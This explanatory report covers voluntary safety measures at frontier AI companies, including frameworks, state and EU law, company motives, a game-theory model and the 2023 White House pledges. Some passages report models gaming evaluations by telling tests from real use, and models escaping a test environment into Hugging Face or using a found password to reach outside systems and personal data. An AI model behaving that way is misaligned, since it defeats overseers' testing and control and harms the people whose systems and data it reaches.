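# Voluntary safeguards at AI companies: what developers adopt, why, and how far it slows them

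## What voluntary safeguards are and where they act

Voluntary safeguards are safety measures that AI developers adopt without being legally required to. A company may test a new model for dangerous abilities before it sells access, invite outsiders to attack the model, keep it from the general public for some months, or stop training it altogether. These measures matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and governments have only recently begun to regulate them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to make some practices legal requirements. The public's protection therefore depends a good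 deal on what companies do when a safeguard would delay or prevent a launch.

A safeguard has to be specific enough that someone could, in principle, tell if the company failed to carry it out. "We develop AI responsibly" is a statement of principle, because no observable event would show that the company had broken it. "We will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it for two weeks" is a promise of a safeguard, because the laboratory would know if it got less time. Voluntary safeguards differ from legal duties and contract terms in who can enforce them. A regulator or a court can penalise a company for breaching a legal duty. The other party can enforce a contract term, so a bank that buys access to a model can sue over a broken promise about its data, or waive the promise, and the public has no say. Only the company's own staff and directors, and outsiders who can embarrass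 the company or take business elsewhere, can hold it to a voluntary safeguard.

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. A company that adopts a measure because it fears a future law, or because an official has pressed it to, still acts voluntarily in this sense, and the pressure is part of its motive. Practices also move from one category to another. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, describes published safety policies in its findings as a best practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily, and it makes them compulsory for the largest developers.

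### Safeguards through a model's life

Development begins with pretraining, the largest stage of training. It produces the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who steals the weights has the model without the company's filters and monitoring, so the earliest safeguard is security, which means giving few people access and closely watching what leaves the company's network. Security costs money and inconveniences researchers, but it does not delay or limit a release unless the company holds a model back because its defences are not ready. Developers can also run capability tests, which measure whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, on copies saved partway through training. The tests take little time, but stopping the run because of a bad result causes a delay, which is expensive if the company has no other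 work for its chips.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for success at tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A test of the freshly pretrained model can therefore miss abilities that appear later. The safeguards at this stage are repeated capability tests and monitoring of the training itself, for example for signs that the model is cheating at its tasks. These can run alongside the training without delaying the release, but they do delay it if the developer waits for the results before continuing.

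Many companies then use the model internally, and may use it to build later models. This internal deployment can start well before the public hears of the model. A company can test the model before giving staff access, log what it does and restrict which systems it can reach. These safeguards don't limit the public release, and they delay it only if the company's own engineers were relying on the model to finish the product. They may well slow the company's research, though, and outsiders have almost no way to see whether a company uses them.

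Most safeguards act around the time a model is released. Capability tests delay the release by as long as they take to run, but cause no delay if the company runs them while it is still preparing the product. The same is true of red-teaming, which means trying to make a model do harm or fail. Outside evaluators, who test the model independently of the developer, delay the release only if the company gives them time before the launch and waits for their findings. A system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards, takes some staff time but doesn't delay or narrow the release.

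Two other measures do restrict use of the model. In a limited release, the company gives the model only to chosen users, or releases it in stages, which delays access for those in later stages. With request filters, the public gets the model on schedule, but a second system blocks some requests, such as those for help with a pathogen. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer filters because they don't delay the release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added safeguards and released the models.

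Test results also deserve less trust than they once did. The same authors found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. This makes safeguards after release more important. A developer can monitor how people use the model, ban accounts, and publish incident reports. These measures don't delay release, and they restrict access only for the users the company cuts off, unless an incident is bad enough for the company to withdraw the model. Incident reports mainly harm the company's reputation. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post,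 according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a published policy in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It brings together these measures, which a company could otherwise easily drop when it is busy. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Under a framework's central rule, if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards, the company must have those safeguards in place before it takes some further step, such as release.

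Suppose, for example, that a company worried about hacking sets its threshold at a model that can break into a typical corporate network without human help. For the test, its engineers build ten simulated networks and give the model one attempt at each. Three or more successes count as crossing the threshold. The required response is to offer the model only to vetted security firms until the company's filters stop 95% of the attack requests that a red team sends. If the model breaks into only two networks, the company can launch it publicly without meeting that requirement.

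Even this clear rule leaves the company a lot of discretion. A model that can break into a quarter of such networks will score three or more in about 47% of runs of the test, so the decision to restrict it is close to a coin toss. If the engineers run the test twice and count only the lower score, the chance of a restriction falls to about 22%. They might do this in good faith, because they think the first run had a bug. Real frameworks are also much vaguer than "three out of ten", and the company that wrote the rule usually runs the test, interprets the result and decides whether the response is good enough.

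If a company's safeguards are not ready when a rival is about to launch, a strict framework implies a unilateral pause, meaning that the company stops training or release whatever its rivals do. Anthropic once made such a promise and later removed it. A framework can also permit milder measures such as pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The law matters here because a company can edit its own framework.

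### What the law requires as of December 2026

On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first American state law of its kind. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for reinforcement learning and other later training. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. They must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

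SB 53 lists ten topics that the framework must address, including thresholds, but it does not set the thresholds themselves. The table compares what the statute requires of a large developer with what it leaves open.

| Safeguard | Required in California | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, comply with it, review it yearly | Where thresholds lie and what response follows |
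| Capability tests | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results by the time of release | Which tests to run, and for how long |
| Outside evaluators | Describe the approach to using them; disclose how far they were involved | How much access and time they get |
| Security of weights | Describe the practices in the framework | The level of protection |
| Internal deployment | Send the state confidential risk summaries, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Which internal uses to restrict |
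| Limited release | Publish any general restrictions on use | Whether to restrict access at all |
| Incident reports | Tell the state within 15 days; tell an authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Telling the public |
| Pause or pacing | Nothing specific | The whole decision, unless the company's framework promises one |

Under the exception in the last row, a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a promise to pause becomes legally binding once it is in the framework. But the company may change the text if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies therefore still choose what their frameworks contain, but they have a legal duty to follow them until they change them. This gives a cautious lawyer some reason to advise writing less into a framework, though it doesn't show that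 companies have followed such advice. The statute also gives them a reason to hesitate, since anyone can read the justification for a change.

The reporting duty is also limited to incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's servers but hurts nobody could easily fall outside this definition, so a developer that discloses such an incident may be doing more than California requires. Reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests, but from January 2027 the public will get an annual summary without names.

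SB 53 is a deliberately light law. Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 leaves out many of its stricter requirements. In *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), John Bailey defends starting with mandatory transparency, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That seems right, but a disclosure rule alone cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model that it has described accurately.

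New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, but neither was in force at the start of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to implement, publish and follow frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Its revenue threshold is the same as California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois goes further and is the first state to require an annual independent audit of a large developer's compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. Until then, hiring an auditor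 to check a framework remains voluntary under these state laws.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Two laws signed on 9 September 2026 set criteria for designating independent verification organisations and create a register of AI auditors, due by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Nine days later, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop further safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

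The European Union requires more than California does. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. For models that pose "systemic risk", the most capable class, Article 55 requires providers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents and to secure the model. Red-teaming, which is optional in California, is therefore a legal duty for frontier developers that sell in Europe. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. At 3%, a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per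 violation.

The EU's code of practice is only partly voluntary, because a company that does not sign it must meet the AI Act's requirements some other way. Signatories accept fairly detailed obligations. For example, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must name who inside the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work and who provides assurance, and must give those people money, staff and computing power. Enforcement is at an early stage. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers before the regulator.

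The boundary between voluntary and required safeguards could move again. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft is not binding, but SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it.

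### Five questions for each case

Because the law leaves so much to the companies, the record of what they have done has to carry most of the weight. The cases run from OpenAI's staged release of a language model in 2019 to the White House accord of September 2026, and the same five questions apply to each:

1. What did the company promise or do?
2. What reason did it give?
3. What other motives does the evidence support?
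4. How much time or revenue did the safeguard cost?
5. Did the company keep to it when that became expensive?

A company's own statement can settle the second question but almost never the third, since a firm that held a model back out of fear would make much the same announcement as one that did so for publicity. The fourth is often the hardest to answer, because companies seldom publish the launch date they would otherwise have chosen. The fifth can't yet be answered for some safeguards, because keeping them hasn't required companies to give up much.

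## Why a company would limit itself

A company might delay a launch because its managers fear the model, its lawyers fear a lawsuit, or it doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone who would sign up. Usually several of these reasons apply at once, and people in the same company may disagree about which one matters. It is still useful to separate them because they lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. For example, a company that tests its models to please regulators will probably test less once the regulators lose interest.

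### Belief in the danger

The simplest explanation is that the people in charge think their product could do enormous harm. Their public statements are consistent with this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). On 26 October 2026 Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus, the document a company must issue before it first sells stock to the public.

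A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company sincerely believes, though, because companies list everything that could go wrong partly so that shareholders can't complain later that nobody warned them. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. That willingness may be weak, or Anthropic may not have wanted to scare off investors, in which case its managers are more worried than the document suggests.

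If a company limits itself because its managers believe AI is dangerous, it should take precautions that outsiders can't see, such as restricting its own internal use of a model, and keep them when they become expensive. It should also give its safety methods away, since it wants rivals' models to be safe too. But this belief doesn't always slow a company down, because managers who also think their rivals are careless have a reason to develop powerful AI first.

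Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of belief than any of these statements. The company refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk". As Nolan reports, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic told investors that the fight could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The refusal probably also won it admirers among its staff, but a company that cared only about sales could simply have agreed to the government's terms.

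### Regulation and lawsuits

A company can also limit itself to head off government regulation. If an industry can point to its own rules, legislators have less reason to write stricter ones. If this is the motive, safeguards should appear when a bill looks likely to pass, be easy for officials to see, and lapse when the threat does. There is good general evidence for this motive. Jennifer Nash compared American trade associations' environmental codes and found that they emerged only in industries that the public and government thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. In AI, the September 2026 pact between the White House and six companies fits the pattern, at least from the outside. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked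 on.

Companies may have a better chance of shaping a law than of preventing one. SB 53 wrote existing practice into law, so the main developers could comply without changing much. A company that wanted this outcome would adopt a practice early, publicise it and then lobby to make it the legal standard. A company that simply thought the practice was good would do the same, so the lobbying alone is weak evidence of motive.

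Fear of lawsuits is a financial motive and is easier to document. Reuters saw Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026, about a month before the public did. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), Anthropic wrote that customers and users could bring claims against it over the actions of rogue AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and that the legal framework was uncertain. The agents have deep access to customers' systems and can run for days. Duball quotes Anthropic's warning of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* notes that the company also isn't sure its contracts would protect it.

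These possibilities are realistic. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus that four of its models had got into real outside systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, which may reassure a safety researcher but wouldn't necessarily help the company in court.

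OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege that the company violated a California computer-fraud law and that the agents' autonomy is no defence. The outcome matters to every developer because the law has not settled who is liable for an autonomous system, as Kovacs (2026) points out in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document their controls.

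A company that fears lawsuits will keep careful records and concentrate on harms with an identifiable victim who can sue. The chatbot startup Character.AI, for example, tightened its rules for minors after families sued it. Liability gives the weakest incentive to prevent catastrophes, the risks that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he fears most, because victims can't collect more than a company and its insurers can pay. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A $500 billion loss would already bankrupt most developers, so the prospect of a $5 trillion loss gives them little more reason for caution.

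### Customers, staff and reputation

Some safeguards earn back their cost by attracting customers. A bank wants a model that won't leak its data or delete its files, and may pay more to a developer that seems careful. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, and that it relies on a small number of customers and distribution channels for a large part of its revenue. That gives each large customer considerable influence over which safeguards the company keeps.

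But customers don't want every safeguard. A filter that blocks weapons research will also block some ordinary biology, and a biologist who pays for the model sees only the blocked biology. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes a release in which Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. OpenAI was limiting the release of its own model, Astra, at about the same time. Anthropic may have cut protection to please customers, or it may have built filters that make fewer mistakes. Telling which would require comparing how many dangerous requests get through the old and new filters. In general, a company that wants to please customers will keep the safeguards that protect them and weaken those that protect only other people.

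A company may limit itself to attract and keep researchers, who are harder to replace than customers. Few researchers can build a frontier model, many of them worry about what they are building, and any of them could get a job with a rival. A developer can attract them with a reputation for caution, but then has to maintain it. Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation and quit within the year. According to The State of AI, a news site, Coxon called the company's safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. Coxon also accused the company of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports Anthropic's reply that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". If hiring is the motive, a company should protect the safeguards that its own researchers care about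 and can check, and be particularly reluctant to break a promise made to them.

A company may also limit itself to improve its reputation with the wider public. A company that warns about its model's power is also advertising that power. *The State of AI* argues that talk of existential risk has worked as product differentiation for Anthropic, setting it apart as the careful lab. A company that wanted only the publicity would announce its safeguards loudly, choose inexpensive ones and stay quiet about failures. But a reputation for caution can also hurt a company, as Anthropic's has with the Trump administration. Anthropic warned investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

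### Burdening rivals and covering for delays

A less flattering motive for promoting safety rules is that they may hurt a company's competitors more than they hurt the company itself. If complying with a law costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in sales spends 0.1% of its revenue, while one with $100 million spends 20%. The large company could rationally lobby for such a law, and people made this charge of regulatory capture against the proposals to pace AI development in 2026. The suspicion is older than those proposals. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) mentions an "ongoing argument" that AI leaders stoke fears of rogue AI to get the regulatory environment that benefits them most. The same week, Amodei was in Washington urging lawmakers to restrict chip sales to China, which would slow Chinese competitors.

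The general evidence that AI companies support regulation to burden rivals is fairly weak, because a person who sincerely thought AI was dangerous would also want rules for rivals and want to keep chips from governments they distrusted. The exemptions in a company's preferred rules are more informative. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties, which would be odd in a law meant to crush startups. A company that wanted to burden rivals would oppose such exemptions, and would resist any rule that burdened it more than them.

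It is harder to detect when a company uses safety as an excuse for a delay. A company that is short of computing power, or whose new model is disappointing, can hold the model back and say it needs more safety testing, which sounds better than admitting the real reason. Such shortages do happen. Mills reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had underestimated its computing needs, and warned that without enough computing power it might be unable to serve its customers adequately. This does not show that Anthropic ever used safety as an excuse. If a company did, the delay would probably end when new chips arrived rather than when the tests finished. The company would probably also be vague about what the tests had to show, so there is less reason to suspect one that states its release condition in advance.

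### The race to the top

Amodei's case for Anthropic's existence depends on several of these motives influencing other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a careful company can reduce the risk from everyone's models. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract the best people, which pushes rivals to match those practices. Its detailed published analyses of the risks also help the public oversee the whole industry. He calls this a "race to the top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

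The most concrete argument is about recruitment. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. Whenever such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them. He thinks customers and the media sometimes exert the same kind of pressure.

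The race to the top is plausible because companies compete hard for researchers. But the person describing it runs the company that the story makes look good, and he doesn't list the practices or the rivals that changed. The spread of safety frameworks fits his account, though the threat of regulation could also explain it. A rival that is losing candidates over a safety framework can also publish its own without accepting the same restrictions. The race to the top should therefore work best for safeguards that job candidates can see and rivals can easily copy, and much less well for a three-month delay.

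Critics also reply that a leading company speeds up the race it says it wants to make safer. Its rivals see what is possible and hurry to catch up, and investors put more money into the field. Amodei largely concedes this. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leader, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly. He thinks the company's record vindicates the strategy overall, and says that it has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission.

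Whether the strategy helps depends on the size of the two effects, and nobody has measured either. Suppose the industry releases ten frontier models a year and each has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, so the chance of at least one accident in a year is a little under 10%. If a careful leader persuades everyone to halve the risk per model, but its success also doubles the number of releases, the yearly chance is still a little under 10%, because the extra releases offset the gain in safety. Anthropic's business plan adds to this concern. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company plans to have its models do the work of improving their successors, and claims that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this.

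### A game with two companies

A simple game theory example shows why competition makes safeguards hard to keep, and what could change that. Two companies have each built a new model and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to delay for testing or release now. If both delay, each gets a payoff of 8. If both release now, each gets 6, because they split the same customers and have more accidents to deal with. If only one releases now, it takes most of the market and gets 10, while the other gets 4. The numbers are invented and measure only what the company cares about. The table gives one company's payoff for each combination of choices.

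| The company's choice | If the rival delays | If the rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for testing | 8 | 4 |
| Release now | 10 | 6 |
| Release now, with a loss of 3 for an untested release | 7 | 3 |

Without the loss, the company does better by releasing now, whatever the rival does. If the rival delays, the company gets 10 by releasing and 8 by delaying. If the rival releases, the company gets 6 by releasing and 4 by delaying. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and get 6 each, although they would get 8 each if both delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither company is reckless or stupid.

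Now suppose that any company that releases an untested model loses 3, through a lawsuit or lost customers. If the rival delays, releasing brings 7 and delaying brings 8. If the rival releases, releasing brings 3 and delaying brings 4. Delaying is now better in both cases, so both companies test their models and get 8. Any loss above 2 would be enough, because without the loss, releasing early brings 2 more than delaying, whatever the rival does.

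Managers act on the loss they expect, so optimism about accidents can be enough to remove the incentive for restraint. A lawsuit that would cost 12 and has a one-in-four chance of happening carries an expected loss of 3, which is enough to change the decision. If managers put the chance at one in ten, they expect to lose only 1.2, so they go ahead with the release.

It also matters who bears the loss. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, as Ortutay reports. But sharing a loss weakens each company's reason to be careful. Suppose each untested release causes a total loss of 3, split equally between the two companies. A company that releases alone now gets 8.5, more than the 8 it would get if both waited. If both release, each gets 3, more than the 2.5 it would get by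 waiting while the other released. The same total loss no longer deters either company, because each escapes half the damage it causes. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes this problem in other industries, where the whole industry often bears the costs of failing to regulate itself. Shared losses do give companies a strong reason to want a common rule, since each would get 8 with one and 3 without it.

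If only one company expects the loss of 3, perhaps because its managers have a conscience or its customers are more demanding, that company delays and gets 4, while its rival releases and gets 10. This is roughly Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. In these terms, a race to the top is an attempt to make the rival bear the loss too, by taking away its recruits and customers.

The game leaves out the fact that real companies face this choice repeatedly, which can give them a reason to wait. Suppose both companies have been waiting, and that if either releases early, the other will never wait again. The company that breaks this truce gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so it should keep the truce if it expects at least one more round. But it must be able to see whether its rival really tested, and a company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead may not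 expect another round. The game also includes only two developers, while in reality there are more, and any one of them can end the truce for all by releasing early. It also leaves out options between full release and delay, such as a limited release.

The most serious omission from the payoffs is harm to the public. They count harm to a stranger from an untested model only if that stranger can sue or embarrass the company, so two companies could both be content with an outcome that was terrible for the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes a similar complaint about the prospectus, which has little on the risks to everyone else.

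### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves, and the chemical industry's attempt produced unusually good data. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its American trade association responded by requiring all members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied whether the programme reduced pollution.

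The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. Members were meant to work towards lower pollution, but each set its own targets. They assessed themselves every year, and the chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks often take a similar approach.

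King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including years before and after the programme began. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Without that adjustment, members would have looked dirtier because they were mostly large firms.

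Larger and better-known firms were more likely to be members, as one would expect if reputation was the motive. So were firms that polluted more than others in their line of business. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a stricter method, which allows for permanent differences between firms, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. They therefore advise caution about concluding that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped its members improve. They also admit that members might have reported their emissions more honestly, or might have had fewer easy improvements left to make.

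The industry as a whole still cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and the decline sped up after 1990, mostly among firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the firms that hadn't joined. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credits the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The industry answered that it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

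American nuclear operators had a better experience. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to review each plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work they draw on, judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's job was also easier because it dealt with fewer companies and regulation had reduced the competition between them.

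Two industries are too few to prove a rule, but the difference in enforcement is suggestive. King later argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of government action or pressure from outside groups, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. Frontier AI has few companies, like nuclear power, but in most other ways it looks more like chemicals, or worse. Competition is fierce, and there is no public register of dangerous model behaviour to match the emissions reports, so a researcher who wanted to repeat King and Lenox's study on AI developers would have very little data.

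### Conviction and cost

All of this makes it hard to infer a company's motive from its good behaviour. A developer that publishes a system card may be worried about its model, or its lawyers and sales staff may have asked for one. A safeguard that a company keeps even though it hurts the business is stronger evidence of conviction than one that helps the business, because fewer other motives can explain it.

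Giving up a launch can be much stronger evidence of a company's sincerity than publishing a system card. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a company is equally likely to be sincere or to want only good publicity. If 95% of sincere companies and 90% of publicity-seekers publish system cards, seeing one raises the chance of sincerity from 50% to only about 51%. Now suppose that 40% of sincere companies would give up a billion-dollar launch over a bad test result, but only 5% of publicity-seekers would. If the company gives up the launch, the chance that it is sincere rises to about 89%.

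A safeguard's cost is evidence of sincere concern only if the company could foresee it, since an unexpected cost just shows that somebody miscalculated. It also has to be a net cost. A company that loses a month of sales and gains a hundred excellent researchers may have made a good bargain. Dropping a safeguard under pressure doesn't prove that a company's concern was fake. In the two-company game, sincere managers who expect to lose the market may also release if they think a less careful rival would otherwise take their place.

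## The White House and Seoul pledges, and how well they were kept

In July 2023 seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight safety promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, Adobe and Palantir, made the same promises that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made more demanding promises. These pledges are a good first test because many companies promised the same things at about the same time, and outsiders have since graded the results.

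### The eight promises of 2023

Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, each company agreed to:

1. red-team its models, using its own staff and outsiders, for risks such as biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias
2. share information about dangers with governments and other companies
3. protect unreleased model weights against thieves and disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who find flaws
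5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
6. publish reports on what its models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests
7. research social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

Most of these eight promises would hardly slow a launch. Red-teaming could, but the text sets no minimum length for the tests and names no result that would stop a release. A company could keep all eight and still release a model that had done very badly in its tests, as long as it reported the results.

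The stated reasons for the pledge include both safety and business. Its text calls red-teaming essential for successful products, public confidence and guarding against threats to national security. The companies may also have hoped that a public pledge would weaken the case for a law, although the text describes it as a step towards legal rules.

A clause on scope narrows the promises further. Those that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful" than the company's current best. If a company whose best model scores 80 on some overall measure of ability then releases a cheap model that scores 75, it has not promised to red-team the cheap one, even if that model has far more users or is better at biology.

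The original wording covered even less. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, report that the July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current best, which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind its rivals could have released one model after another without the pledges covering any of them. When the second group of companies joined, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

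The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. They did not specify whose regulations would count. California and the EU now regulate some of these issues, so a company could argue that its promises have lapsed. A critic could answer that only a federal law would end a pledge to the White House. President Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI did not cancel the promises.

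Nobody had the job of checking on the companies, which is also how the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began.

### Grading the White House promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. One is whether the company reports its models' limitations, and another is whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. They considered only documents that the 16 companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

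In the published version, Wang and colleagues give an average score of 52%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The table shows some of the best and worst results, with a rough judgement of what each promise costs or earns a company.

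| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it | Cost or benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | All 16 | Doubles as advertising |
| Join a forum for sharing information | All 16 | Very cheap |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | Average of 84% among the eight that make them | Some engineering, helped by a shared industry standard |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 | Cheap, but may help rivals |
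| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Average of 34%, with eight companies at zero | Fairly cheap, but brings flaws to light |
| Protect model weights | Average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero | Expensive, but protects the company's own property |
| Red-team for every listed type of risk | 2 of 16 | Needs time and rare experts |
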